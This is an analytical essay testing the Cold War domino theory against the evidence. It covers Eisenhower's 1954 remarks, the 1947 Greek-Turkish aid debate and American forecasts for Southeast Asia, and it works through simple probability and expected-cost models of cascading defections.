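# The domino theory and Cold War fears of allied defection, tested against the evidence

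## What the domino theory claimed and how it can be tested

The domino theory was the claim that the fall of one country to communism would cause its neighbours, and then theirs, to fall. American presidents from Harry Truman to Ronald Reagan invoked some form of it, and it was a leading public reason for the American war in Vietnam. The name comes from a press conference in Washington on 7 April 1954, when a reporter asked President Dwight D. Eisenhower why Indochina (today's Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia) mattered. France was then losing a war there to the Vietminh, a communist-led Vietnamese nationalist movement.

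In *The President's News Conference* (1954), Eisenhower first discussed the tin, tungsten and rubber at stake, and the people who would pass under dictatorship, as some 450 million Asians already had. He then described the "falling domino" principle. If the first domino in a row is knocked over, he said, what happens to the last is "the certainty that it will go over very quickly". His row ran from Indochina through Burma, Thailand and the Malay Peninsula to Indonesia, and beyond it he saw a threat to Japan, Formosa (Taiwan), the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand.

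It is hard to say how firmly Eisenhower meant this. The historian Edwin Moïse points out in *The Domino Theory* that Eisenhower went from a "certainty" to a "possible sequence of events" within a few sentences. He had also wavered in private the day before. In the top-secret minutes of the National Security Council (1954), the president's committee of senior advisers, he rejects the notion that losing Indochina must mean losing the rest of Southeast Asia. Minutes later, Moïse recounts, he called Indochina the first in a row of dominoes.

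The statement was part of the wider policy of containment, which aimed to prevent the further spread of Soviet and communist power. The United States mostly left alone the countries where communists already ruled and tried to stop communism spreading elsewhere with money, arms, alliances and, in Korea from 1950, troops. A draft policy of February 1952, later published by the State Department, aimed to keep Southeast Asian countries out of the communist orbit and help them develop "the will and ability to resist communism from within and without". That left the question of why a great power should fight for places of little value to it. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, the political scientist Randall Schweller (1994) explains that the answer depends on how states respond to an expanding power. Defending remote places can make sense, even at great sacrifice, if states tend to align with whoever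 is expanding. But if they join forces against the expanding power, such interventions are unnecessary and may unite the locals against the intervener.

### Four ways for a country to fall

Real dominoes fall because the one behind hits them. Countries have no such single mechanism, and the metaphor runs together at least four.

One way communism might spread is for a new communist state to attack its neighbour, or to arm and shelter rebels there. *ORE 29-50*, a CIA paper of 1950, said that the fall of Indochina would give the communists a second staging area, besides China, for operations against the rest of mainland Southeast Asia. At the National Security Council meeting of 6 April 1954, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, reported five Chinese divisions on the Indochinese border and about 200,000 more men within some 300 miles. Vice President Richard Nixon thought the real problem was subversion.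 He said the war in Indochina was a civil war, and an alliance able to stop an army at a frontier might be of no use against a revolt in Indonesia or a few thousand infiltrators in Malaya.

If communism spreads by proximity, the countries nearest to communist power should fall first, so Moïse finds the mention of Burma very odd. Burma had a long and almost undefended border with China, crossed by wartime roads, yet it had not fallen even though China had been communist since 1949. Indochina had about 8 percent of China's land and 5 percent of its population, and it barely touched Burma.

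A communist victory might also inspire rebels who received no weapons from the victors. George Kennan, the diplomat who first set out containment in print, worried in 1947 about people who joined communist movements mainly because they saw them as the coming thing. Schweller quotes him and classes this behaviour as "wave of the future", a phrase that President Kennedy applied to China and the communists in 1963. A country is at risk if it already has discontented people and a party to organise them, and sharing a border with a fallen country matters little. One would therefore expect governments to fall in scattered places rather than in sequence from neighbour to neighbour.

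Governments that depend on American protection may also lose faith in it and make terms with an adversary before anyone attacks them. This argument rests on American credibility, meaning how far others believe that the United States will keep its promises and carry out its threats. Many writers date this "psychological domino theory" to the 1960s, but Moïse finds it in the argument from the late 1940s on. The effect does not depend on distance, since a government in Europe can lose faith as easily as one in Bangkok. The idea has also outlived the communist bloc. In *The Domino Theory refuses to fall*, McCallion (2024) finds that both candidates in that year's presidential debate expressed a belief that American interests depend on a visible readiness to fight anywhere.

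Finally, the adversary may grow bolder. Soviet or Chinese leaders who see the United States give way in one place may push harder in another, even if no ally changes its mind. In 1965, Nixon said that all of Southeast Asia would be lost if South Vietnam fell. When he defended the theory as president in 1970, he claimed only damage to morale. According to Moïse, he said that the fall of South Vietnam would be "immensely discouraging" to non-communist Asia and "ominously encouraging" to China and the Soviet Union.

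These mechanisms call for different evidence. In *War and Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1988) distinguishes two American fears about Vietnam: that communist influence would increase greatly in Southeast Asia, and that the United States would be seen as lacking the resolve to protect its interests elsewhere. Evidence that Thailand stayed out of communist hands addresses the first fear but doesn't show how the Soviet Union behaved on other continents. Eisenhower's worry about Japan was economic and fits none of the four mechanisms. He thought that Japan would lose Southeast Asia as a trading area and would have to turn to the communist countries to survive.

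### Balancing, bandwagoning and feedback

The fear that allies would defect rests on a general belief about how states choose sides. Balancing is joining or arming with others against the strongest or most threatening power. Bandwagoning is joining that power, out of fear or for reward. Scholars disagree over which of these alternatives belong in the definitions, and three versions are in use.

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) defines the terms by power. States balance when they join the weaker coalition and bandwagon when they join the stronger. Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) defines them by threat, which depends on a state's power, its nearness, its capacity to attack and how aggressive it seems. States balance when they ally with others against the main threat and bandwagon when they align with it. Schweller returns to the everyday sense of bandwagoning,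 which is joining the side that looks likely to win. States often do this for gain, sometimes when nothing threatens them, and he thinks Walt's definition leaves such states out. His examples include Japan in 1940, where the catchphrase was "Don't miss the bus". After German victories that May left French and Dutch colonies in Asia exposed, Japan dropped its neutral policy and joined the Axis.

The same act can count as balancing or bandwagoning, depending on the definition. A small Asian state that keeps its American alliance after communists win next door is bandwagoning by Waltz's definition, because the United States led the stronger Cold War bloc. By Walt's definition it is balancing, because the threat comes from across the border. Under Schweller's, the answer depends on which side its government expected to win and what it hoped to gain.

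Systems theorists describe the same contrast in terms of feedback. In negative feedback, a change provokes reactions that reverse it, as when a thermostat cuts the heating in a room that gets too warm. Balancing works this way because each conquest brings more opponents together. In positive feedback, a change leads to more change in the same direction, and Schweller compares bandwagoning to a ball rolling down an incline. The domino theory depends on positive feedback. Jervis argues that governments that believe in the theory are prone to fight because they think even a small loss can start a self-perpetuating cycle. He also argues that leading powers often underestimate how strongly other states will balance.

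Accommodation and resistance can both occur in one region. *ORE 29-50* judged that the fall of Indochina might well lead Thailand and Burma to accommodate the feared power, that is, to improve relations with it without joining its side or adopting its system. It expected the effect on India to depend on how Burma fell. If Burma collapsed from within, it expected unfavourable trends in India to speed up, but if a foreign army overran Burma, it expected the Indian government to stiffen against communism.

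### The arithmetic of a chain

"Certainty" that the last domino will fall is a strong claim, because every domino before it must fall too. Suppose that five countries stand in line behind one that has already fallen. Each falls with probability *p* if the country before it has fallen, and otherwise stays up. The probability that the last one falls is then *p*⁵, which is 0.59 when *p* is 0.9, 0.17 when *p* is 0.7 and 0.03 when *p* is 0.5. For the last country to be 95 percent likely to fall, each step has to be about 99 percent likely.

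A common shock, by contrast, is one event that affects many countries at once, without passing from one to the next. An example would be an American withdrawal that every government in the region watches and interprets for itself. Here we assume that each of the five countries falls with the same probability *p* as before, but independently of the others.

| *p* | Chain: last country falls | Chain: average number of falls | Shock: last country falls | Shock: average number of falls |
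|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The chance that all five countries fall is the same for a chain and a shock. In a chain, countries fall in order until one holds, whereas a shock can bring down the farthest country and spare the nearest. If the probability of each fall is 0.7, the chance that all five stay standing is 30% in a chain and about 0.2% in a shock.

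The remedies also differ. In a chain, one well-defended country protects every country behind it. With *p* at 0.9, lowering only the chance of the first fall to 0.5 cuts the last country's risk from 0.59 to 0.33. Against a common shock, strengthening Thailand does not protect Indonesia. In a 1964 memorandum on Vietnam, the CIA's estimators rejected the chain in favour of something like a common shock. Eisenhower's government was already trying to strengthen the countries in the chain in May 1954. Moïse reports that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said the theory assumed countries faced the threat singly, and need not apply if an alliance bound them together. The next day, Eisenhower said he was working to keep the rest of the row standing.

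So far *p* has stayed fixed, but it rises in a cascade, a chain in which each defection makes the next more likely. If *p* starts at 0.7 and rises by 0.05 with every fall, the last country's risk is 0.32, compared with 0.17 when *p* stays at 0.7. If each fall instead alarms the remaining countries into balancing, so that *p* drops by 0.05 each time, the risk is 0.08.

We can observe each such experiment only once. Jervis rightly warns that when someone expects a thing to happen nine times in ten, a single failure does not show the judgement to have been wrong. But the failure is still evidence against it. If a forecaster said 0.9 and a sceptic said 0.1, one non-event shifts the odds ninefold towards the sceptic. The strength of the evidence also depends on where the chain stops. With *p* at 0.9, the fifth country survives 41 percent of the time, so Indonesia's survival alone would be weak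 evidence against the theory. The first country in line survives only 10 percent of the time, so its survival would be stronger evidence.

A harder problem, raised by the economist Bryan Caplan at Econlib in 2019, is that leaders who believe the domino theory will work to keep countries from falling to communism. If they succeed, the prediction fails because people acted on it. This is a fair point, but it would excuse any failed forecast of this kind unless the theory's defenders can show which American action saved which country, and how.

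### What counts as a fall

Officials used "loss" for several different outcomes. In the strictest sense, it meant that a country had a communist government. In a looser sense, it meant that the existing government stayed in power but changed sides. *SE 52*, an American intelligence estimate from the early 1950s, judged that after a Vietminh victory Thailand would almost certainly begin to reorient itself towards the communist bloc unless it received an American guarantee. Thai accommodation would then probably drive Burma, and possibly Indonesia, out of neutrality and into "one or the other" of the two blocs. The estimate therefore described a series of realignments, and the later ones might have favored Washington.

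Accommodation is a looser outcome still. In 1961 the State and Defense Departments told Kennedy that losing South Vietnam would make it nearly certain that the rest of Southeast Asia and Indonesia would move to "complete accommodation with Communism, if not formal incorporation within the Communist bloc". That phrase covers two outcomes that a Thai or an Indonesian would have found very different to live under. Moïse, who quotes the memorandum, notes that such strong wording had not previously appeared in a formal paper from so wide a group. The weakest outcomes on the scale are cooler relations and doubt. State Department planners predicted that communist success in Indochina would further undermine Western Europe's confidence in the West. *NIE 50-61*, a 1961 estimate, treated a South Vietnamese swing to neutralism and a communist takeover as events with the same kind of impact on the region.

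The verdict on the theory depends on this choice. Caplan counts communist governments from 1954 and finds three after North Vietnam (South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia), which he calls far from a crushing disconfirmation. But all three were in Indochina, which was Eisenhower's first domino. None of the other four places Eisenhower named came under a communist government after 1975. Caplan also suggests that a numerate believer in 1954 might have forecast three to five new communist countries within five to ten years. By 1964 the count beyond North Vietnam was still zero.

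The answer is less clear if a country falls by aligning with a communist power. Moïse notes that Thailand and China were allied against the communist governments of Indochina in the 1980s. Thailand would then count as a fallen domino, although by Walt's definition it was balancing against Vietnam, the victor of 1975. If accommodation or a cooler tone towards Washington is enough, even an exchange of ambassadors with Beijing could count, and it is hard to think of an outcome that would have refuted the theory.

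## Greece and Turkey in 1947: how the expectation arose and why it lasted

Seven years before Eisenhower's press conference, American officials made a similar forecast about the eastern Mediterranean. Communist-led guerrillas were fighting the Greek government in a civil war, and Turkey was keeping a large army mobilised under Soviet pressure. Britain had been helping to fund both governments. In late February 1947 it told Washington that it could no longer afford to, and that Greece alone would need about $250 million for the rest of the year.

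The forecast came on the day the British ambassador delivered his notes. In *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State*, Dean Acheson (1947) summarised them for Secretary of State George Marshall. He reported that Greece and Turkey could not stay independent without aid, and wrote that this "of course" meant that they and the rest of the Middle East would fall. The decision to help took only a few days, and Acheson later admitted that there had been no time for "measured appraisal" (quoted in Leffler, 1985).

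### What officials predicted

On 27 February President Truman brought congressional leaders to the White House, where Marshall read them a statement. The Marshall Foundation's *The Truman Doctrine* (2014), a chapter of a biography of Marshall, gives much of it. Marshall said that if Greece dissolved into civil war, it would very probably emerge as a communist state under Soviet control. Hostile powers would then surround Turkey, and Soviet domination might extend across the Middle East to the borders of India. He also feared for Hungary, Austria, Italy and France, and he called Greece the first crisis in a possible series.

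Acheson's version is the famous one. In his 1969 memoir, which Schweller quotes, he compared Greece to one rotten apple in a barrel that would infect Iran and everything to the east, as well as Africa and Europe. Acheson recalled that Marshall had spoken badly and that he had stepped in to rescue the meeting. This may be unfair to Marshall. Truman's memoirs quote Marshall's statement and do not mention Acheson's remarks, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, kept two copies of Marshall's text in his files. The Marshall Foundation concludes that the two men presented the same facts and that Acheson added the fervour. The forecast therefore did not depend on Acheson's metaphor, because Marshall had already made it in much drier language.

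Acheson repeated the warning to the cabinet on 7 March, saying that if Greece fell into the Russian orbit, Turkey would be affected, and so would Italy, France and the whole of Western Europe. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, March 7, 1947* (1947), he said Greece was only weeks from complete disintegration. He thought the United States could not be certain of success in the Middle East and the Mediterranean if it went in, but that there would be a collapse if it stayed out.

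Julius Krug, the secretary of the interior, observed that the plan conflicted with the decision to pull out of China, where communists were also fighting a government that the United States had supported. Acheson answered that the fundamentals were the same but the "incidences" were different. Truman said that the Chinese Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, would not fight it out, so more help would be like pouring sand down a rat hole. That is a sensible reason for spending the money in Greece, but it does not answer Krug's objection. If the fall of a small, poor country could shake the government in Paris, the fall of the most populous country in the world should have shaken it more.

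Public forecasts varied with the speaker and the occasion. Truman was fairly guarded in his address to Congress on 12 March, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Legislative Origins of the Truman Doctrine* (1973). He said that the effect on Turkey would be "immediate and serious", that disorder "might well" spread through the Middle East, and that struggling peoples elsewhere would face discouragement and "possibly failure". Acheson went further when Congress questioned him later that month. According to the Gisborne Herald's *Aim of U.S. Aid to Near East* (1947), he said that a failure in Greece and Turkey would have immediate and profound effects from the Dardanelles to the China Sea, including in Iran, Iraq, Palestine, Saudi Arabia, India and Burma.

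### Kennan's bandwagon

George Kennan worked out the mechanism more carefully than anyone else that spring, in a lecture to officers and diplomats at the National War College on 28 March, published in *Measures Short of War* (Kennan, 1991). He assessed the region country by country and found rather little danger of direct spread. He thought Communists could probably hold Greece once they had won it, but that their victory would not in itself be an immediate catastrophe for the West. He considered Turkey safe for the time being if its leaders kept their nerve. He did not believe that the Soviet Union could control the rest of the Middle East for long through local sympathisers. Soviet influence in northern Iran had collapsed startlingly fast when Soviet military protection ended.

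He worried most about Western Europe. He said the communist movement there had a pronounced "bandwagon" character. Many of its followers had neither enthusiasm for communism nor illusions about it, and wanted to join before it won. He mentioned Czechoslovak party members with no ideological commitment to the party, and prominent Frenchmen who were quietly making themselves useful to communist leaders. Slovene priests in the Austrian province of Carinthia had signed petitions to transfer it to Yugoslavia, then told foreign journalists that they abhorred the idea but thought it inevitable. Sweden had lent the Soviet Union a billion crowns, which Swedish statesmen privately described as a sort of protection money.

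Kennan thought that even a temporary Soviet advance in the Middle East would give this movement a tremendous push, perhaps enough to tip Italy and France into communist dictatorship. He expected that Spain and Portugal could not hold out long after that, and that Britain could do little but cling to an unhappy neutrality.

Kennan's examples mix defection with accommodation. A Czech official who joins the party for the sake of his career has changed sides, at least formally. The Swedish government had accommodated a dangerous neighbour in return for some goodwill, but it remained a Western democracy. Kennan's forecast for France and Italy also depends on how many of their communists were opportunists, and he gave no estimate of that number.

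He saw that the process could also work in reverse. People who joined a movement because they expected it to win would start to leave when they doubted it. A resounding communist defeat in Greece might therefore lose the communists supporters in countries where the United States had spent nothing. This was his main argument for the aid, and he attached three conditions to it. The problem had to be within American means, inaction had to decidedly help the adversary, and success had to promise benefits well beyond the region. Outside the areas under American occupation, France was the only other country he could think of that might qualify. He doubted that China met any of the conditions.

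### What happened next

Congress approved the aid by large majorities in both houses, and Truman signed the bill on 22 May 1947. The prediction concerned what would happen if the United States abandoned Greece, so it was never tested.

None of the countries on the list, including those in the Middle East, came under a communist government in those years. The Greek government won its civil war in 1949, Turkey stayed independent, and the Italian communists and their allies lost the election of April 1948. American aid may explain all of this or very little of it, so governments' reactions to actual communist gains are a more useful test of the theory.

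The clearest gain was in Czechoslovakia, where the Communist Party took full control in February 1948. The party had won 38 percent of the vote in 1946 and already held the premiership and the interior ministry. The resignation of twelve non-communist ministers gave it the opportunity to take the rest. Czechoslovakia fell in the strictest sense, and the careerists whom Kennan had noticed a year earlier probably made the takeover easier. But Greece had not fallen first, and a strong party inside Czechoslovakia and Soviet power nearby were enough to bring the takeover about.

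Finland signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that April, promising to resist any attack through Finnish territory by Germany or its allies, with Soviet help if necessary. It stayed out of Western alliances for the rest of the Cold War, but its accommodation went no further. Finland kept its parliament and elections, and in July the communist-led bloc lost seats and then left the government.

Yugoslavia moved in the opposite direction, away from the Soviet Union. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, was a convinced communist whose government had sheltered the Greek guerrillas. He quarrelled with Stalin, and in June 1948 the Cominform, the Soviet-led organisation of communist parties, expelled the Yugoslav party. Tito turned to the West for aid, and in July 1949 he closed the border to the guerrillas. A communist state was now balancing against the Soviet Union, and this helped the Greek government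 win.

Western European governments drew together after the Prague coup. Three weeks later, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg promised in the Brussels Treaty to defend one another. In April 1949 they joined the United States, Canada and five other countries in founding NATO. France and Italy, the two countries Acheson and Kennan had feared for most, were among the founding members.

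This is poor evidence for the belief that communist success leads to more communist success, because the neighbours of the newly fallen country armed and allied against the danger. It is weaker evidence about how allies react when the United States abandons a country, because by 1948 Washington had offered Europe large-scale aid through the Marshall Plan, and governments find it easier to resist a threat when a rich ally supports them. China is a closer test of abandonment. The United States declined to do what might have saved the Nationalists, the communists won in 1949, and no member left the new Atlantic alliance. Still, Europeans may have thought that Washington cared much less about China than about them.

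### Was the fear reasonable?

Two contributors to *Dominoes and Bandwagons* (1991), edited by Jervis and the political scientist Jack Snyder, give different grounds for judging the fear. Deborah Welch Larson's chapter, subtitled "Myth or Reality?", looks at the countries that might defect. Schweller summarises her as arguing that leaders with a weak hold on their own country may join a threatening power to stay in office. He cites her work in discussing the states that gave way to Hitler in the 1930s. Nazi sympathisers had penetrated government and society in Austria, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia and France, which made it easier for these states to give way.

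Larson considers the fear reasonable for some of the countries on Acheson's list but not for others. The Greek state was bankrupt and could not enforce its authority in parts of its territory. Italy and France had the largest communist parties in Western Europe. But Turkey, which was expected to fall next after Greece, was one of the sturdier countries in the region. It had a working government and a large army, and Kennan saw no serious Soviet penetration there.

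Douglas Macdonald's chapter traces the "falling domino principle" to the Truman administration. He pays more attention to the adversary and judges American officials less harshly. In a later article, *Communist Bloc Expansion in the Early Cold War* (1995), he argued that the communist bloc made a real, coordinated effort to expand and that the officials largely understood it correctly. If he was right, they had good reason to treat attacks in different places as connected.

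Macdonald's argument is more persuasive for Korea in 1950, where Stalin approved the North's invasion of the South, than for Greece in 1947. The guerrillas' active backers were Yugoslavia, Albania and Bulgaria. Milovan Djilas, then a senior Yugoslav communist, recalled in *Conversations with Stalin* (1962) that Stalin told a Yugoslav and Bulgarian delegation in February 1948 that the Greek uprising had to stop, because Britain and the United States would never let anyone break their line of communication through the Mediterranean. This suggests that Stalin was not using Greece as the first step in a series. However, the meeting took place eleven months after Truman's speech, and American aid may have contributed to his caution.

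### Why the belief lasted

The men who made these forecasts had watched the 1930s as adults. Hitler had taken one territory after another, and Britain and France had then fought him on worse terms than if they had resisted early. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argues that leaders learn too much from the great events of their own lifetimes and pay too little attention to what was peculiar about them. The war was still recent when Truman gave his address, and he presented the aid as a way to protect what the United States had invested in winning it.

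Hitler's successes did attract followers, and Schweller explains that they wanted territory. Hungary received land from the dismemberment of Czechoslovakia and aligned its foreign policy with Germany's. Bulgaria also had claims on its neighbours. A communist victory in Greece would have offered France and Italy no such gain. The democracies also resisted Hitler in the 1930s, though American officials remembered this less well than the surrender at Munich. Walt, in an exchange that Schweller reports, answered a critic by pointing out that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies reacted vigorously after March 1939, when he occupied what was left of the Czech lands.

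They also tended to see communism as a single force under a single command. The same book by Jervis describes this as a common error, in which people see other governments as more centralised and purposeful than they are. In February 1947, according to the State Department's *Report on the Meeting of the State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee Subcommittee*, officials heard that the Russians had been manoeuvring in the Near East while the Americans negotiated over central Europe, and that communist activity was growing in Turkey, Hungary, Austria, Italy and France. Acheson told the cabinet that Greece was the key to a movement of encirclement.

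Each local communist victory strengthens the same opponent only if Moscow directs every communist party. A party with its own interests may become a rival to Moscow after it wins, as Yugoslavia's did. Kennan thought this could happen in China. American Foreign Relations' *Containment* quotes his suggestion, from the late 1940s, that the men in the Kremlin might find that the Chinese movement had "quietly oozed away between their fingers". Officials were therefore aware that communism could divide, but the idea had little effect on how they counted gains and losses.

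How the administration obtained its money also mattered. Francis Russell, who ran the State Department's Office of Public Affairs, described the problem five days after Truman's speech in *Memorandum on Genesis of President Truman’s March 12 Speech* (Russell, 1947). He wrote that officials and congressional leaders had agreed that the request would fail unless it made clear "the nature and gravity of the world situation". An appeal to help a former ally would not be enough. Kennan submitted a draft that dealt mostly with the needs of the Greek people, but Truman did not use it.

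Clark Clifford, Truman's special counsel, thought the State Department's language was too mild. His assistant, George Elsey, doubted that Greece was the right issue for an all-out challenge to Moscow, but Clifford saw the speech as the opening gun in a campaign to change public opinion. Marshall read the final text in Paris, on his way to a conference in Moscow. According to the Marshall Foundation, he and the diplomat Charles Bohlen protested that the rhetoric was too strong, and Washington replied that Congress would not act without it. About thirty years later, Clifford conceded that the rhetoric was perhaps overheated.

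Accounts differ slightly on what Vandenberg told Truman. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the Truman Doctrine* reports that he told Truman to "scare the hell out of the American people". In Acheson's recollection, he only asked the president to present the problem to the public as he had just heard it. Either way, the administration had reason to expect trouble in Congress. In the closed hearing of 13 March, printed by the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, senators asked why the World Bank could not pay, whether the money was a loan or a gift, and how many other countries would ask for the same. Senator Alexander Smith said that everyone he spoke to called the plan a blank check.

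Officials also described the danger in private, so they did not invent it for Congress. Acheson wrote of a regional collapse in a memorandum to his superior, and Kennan spoke of Italy and France in a closed lecture. But the campaign removed the qualifications. Kennan had three conditions for helping a country, while Truman told Congress that the United States must support free peoples anywhere who were resisting "armed minorities" or "outside pressures". Kennan thought this invited almost every country with problems to apply for help.

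Those words would be used against any president who let a country fall to communism, beginning with Truman himself. After the communist victory in China in 1949, Republicans accused him and Acheson of having lost the country, and Acheson's distinction between the "incidences" of the two cases was no help to him. Lyndon Johnson later told his biographer Doris Kearns that Truman and Acheson had lost their effectiveness the day the communists took China, and that he expected worse for himself if he lost Vietnam. A president could suffer serious political damage if a country fell, but much less if he defended one that had been in no danger, because nobody could prove that it had been safe. Presidents therefore had an incentive to uphold the domino theory whether or not it was true.

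### The insurance argument

None of this shows that the aid was a mistake. A defender can justify it as insurance against a cascade without claiming that one was certain, or even likely. Kennan argued along these lines that flood waters must subside some day, but that this is no reason to welcome them. Acheson added that even a partial collapse would be a disaster. In a passage of his memoir that AZ Quotes reproduces, he wrote that the Soviet Union did not need to win everywhere, since one or two successes offered immense gains.

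Suppose an intervention causes a loss of 10 units and a cascade causes a loss of 100. Without the intervention, the expected loss is 100 times the risk of a cascade. With it, the expected loss is 10 plus 100 times the remaining risk. The intervention is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than 10 percentage points.

| Risk without intervention | Risk with intervention | Expected cost without | Expected cost with | Does it pay? |
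|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3% | 15 | 13 | Yes |
| 60% | 55% | 60 | 65 | No |
| 8% | 0% | 8 | 10 | No |

In the top row, the intervention is worthwhile even though a cascade is unlikely. In the middle row, a cascade is more likely than not, but the intervention is a waste because it hardly changes the odds. A speaker who describes the horrors of a communist Europe has established the harm of 100, but to justify the aid they must also show how far it would reduce the risk.

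By this test the Greek and Turkish aid looks good. Truman pointed out that the $400 million he was asking for was little more than a tenth of one percent of the $341 billion the United States had spent on the Second World War. If a collapse in the Mediterranean might have led to another war on that scale, the aid needed to cut the chance of war by only about 0.12 percentage points to justify its cost. Someone who rejects nearly everything in the rotten-apple speech could still accept this argument.

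The cost was never fixed. Truman told his cabinet that the first sum was "only the beginning". If the cost of an intervention rises from 10 to 50, the intervention has to cut the risk by more than 50 points to be worthwhile, but a leader who asks each year only whether another 10 is worth spending may never check whether it does.

Interventions also fail, and a failure can do more harm than staying out, because a government that loses a country it has publicly sworn to defend also loses credibility. The more a president raises the stakes to win votes for an intervention, the more harm its failure will do. Suppose Greece has a 90 percent chance of falling without American help and a 30 percent chance with it, and that a fall leads to a cascade one time in five. Help then cuts the risk of a cascade from 18 to 6 percent, which is enough to justify the intervention. But if a fall after an American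 commitment leads to a cascade two times in five, because everyone has heard the president say how much depends on Greece, the risk with help is 12 percent. The cut is then only 6 points, which is no longer enough to justify intervening.

The same arithmetic applies to dangers the intervention itself creates. If a great war is a loss of 1,000 on the scale used above, an intervention that makes one more likely by a single percentage point adds an expected loss of 10, equal to the loss from the intervention itself. Acheson told the cabinet that there was some military risk, though he doubted that anything would come of it. Vandenberg thought that sending American officers to advise the Greek and Turkish forces came close to "a potential act of war".

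The risk of losing Western Europe also limits how much it is worth spending on all the interventions meant to prevent that loss. If the risk is 30 percent, three interventions that each cost 10 percent of Western Europe's value already reach the limit, even if together they remove the risk completely. Kennan's conditions kept the number of interventions small, but Truman's sentence about free peoples set no limit. The United States could also protect the valuable countries directly. Money spent on France and Italy made them safer whatever happened in Greece, and from 1948 the Marshall Plan did this on a far larger scale.

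All these calculations rest on a guess about how much an intervention reduces the risk. The Greek case could not improve that guess, because an official who put the danger at 30 percent and one who put it at 3 percent would both have expected Greece, and Europe with it, to probably hold once the aid arrived. Western Europe's behaviour after the Prague coup was better evidence, and it supported the lower estimate.

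## What American officials and analysts predicted for Vietnam, 1950 to 1967

Western Europe had drawn together after Czechoslovakia fell, but recent history in Southeast Asia suggested that countries there could fall one after another. Japan had conquered almost the whole region between 1940 and 1942. The historian Wen-Qing Ngoei (2014), in *The Domino Logic of the Darkest Moment*, argues that the image of falling dominoes came from this conquest. Other scholars have traced it to Woodrow Wilson's ideas about world opinion, to the surrender to Hitler at Munich, or to Greece and Turkey. Ngoei thinks they have looked too far from Southeast Asia, the region Eisenhower was talking about.

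Japanese troops entered French Indochina by agreement with the Vichy government. In December 1941 they invaded Malaya, partly from bases in Indochina and Thailand, and ten weeks later they took Singapore, which the British had called impregnable. By May 1942 Japan also held the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) and the Philippines and was threatening Australia. Eisenhower's 1954 row of dominoes follows much the same route.

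State Department staff returned from a tour of Southeast Asia in August 1950 convinced that the Japanese had "demonstrated the way" for communist China. The officers who travelled with them expected Thailand to fall soon after Indochina and Chinese troops then to advance down the Malay Peninsula, as the Japanese had. Their British hosts agreed, and Malcolm MacDonald, Britain's commissioner-general in the region, told American visitors that Thailand "wouldn't resist at all", as Ngoei recounts in *World War II, Race, and the Southeast Asian Origins*. Both governments also feared that ethnic Chinese in these countries would help an invader.

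Ngoei's argument explains which countries officials expected to fall, and in what order, better than it explains why they expected a chain of collapses, since Acheson had already predicted one starting in Greece without relying on the Japanese example. Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia was also a poor precedent. Japan attacked Malaya, the Philippines and Pearl Harbor within hours, using a powerful fleet and air force that China did not have in 1950. Holding Indochina made it easier for Japan to attack Malaya, but the colonies all fell to a single offensive. British officials noticed part of this problem and thought China would rely mainly on subversion.

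Thailand was a more worrying precedent. Its prime minister, Plaek Phibunsongkhram, known as Phibun, had allied with Japan when Japan was winning, and by 1950 he was in power again. Americans who expected the Thais to join the stronger side had this alliance in mind.

Even in 1950, officials disagreed about how much losing mainland Southeast Asia would matter. *ORE 29-50*, a CIA paper from that October, said that communist control of the region would have serious consequences but "would not be critical to US security interests". The Army and the State Department objected. The historian Lloyd Gardner, who introduces the National Intelligence Council's *Estimative Products on Vietnam 1948-1975* (2005), explains that the analysts had asked only whether the loss would impair America's ability to win a global war. The dissenters wanted more attention to America's position in the world and to the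 neighbouring countries.

### From Laos to Vietnam

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy's inauguration, Eisenhower told him that Laos was critical to American security and that Kennedy had to be ready to intervene there. He warned that a communist victory in the Laotian civil war, which was then possible, would topple all the dominoes of Southeast Asia. In an estimate released through the National Security Archive, American intelligence analysts judged more specifically that the loss of Laos, or perhaps even its division, would almost certainly incline Thailand towards accommodation.

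Kennedy negotiated instead, and a 1962 agreement made Laos nominally neutral, while the CIA trained and armed Hmong fighters for a secret war against the Laotian communists. Thailand drew closer to Washington and later provided air bases for the bombing of North Vietnam. This is only weak evidence against Eisenhower's warning, because Laos had not fallen outright and Secretary of State Dean Rusk had given Thailand a fresh assurance of American protection in March 1962.

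American officials shifted their focus from Laos to Vietnam partly because Vietnam looked like a better place to make a stand. After the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, Walt Rostow, a White House aide, warned against getting involved in Laos and urged attention to Vietnam. He wrote that the first need was to dispel "any perception that we are up against a game we can't handle". Gardner points out that Rostow was arguing about a general kind of war rather than about any particular friendly government. Rostow's argument committed the United States to whoever governed in Saigon.

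The fullest official forecast came in a March 1964 memorandum by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, which President Lyndon Johnson adopted as policy. The memorandum, reprinted in *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam, 1964* (1964), is more careful than the image of dominoes suggests, because it predicted different outcomes for different countries. McNamara wrote that without an independent, non-communist South Vietnam, almost all of Southeast Asia would "probably" be lost. He expected all of Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia to come under communist dominance, and Burma to accommodate communism enough to end American influence there. Indonesia, not yet explicitly communist but likely to become so, would take over Malaysia. Thailand would come under grave pressure but might hold for a time without help, and the Philippines would become shaky. The threat to India, Australia, New Zealand,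 Taiwan, Korea and Japan would greatly increase.

The Malaysian part of this forecast had little to do with Hanoi. Indonesia's president, Sukarno, opposed the creation of Malaysia as a British scheme and had been waging a small war against it since 1963. The outcome of that war might have been the same whatever happened in Saigon, so an Indonesian conquest of Malaysia would have been weak evidence for a chain of defeats that began in Vietnam.

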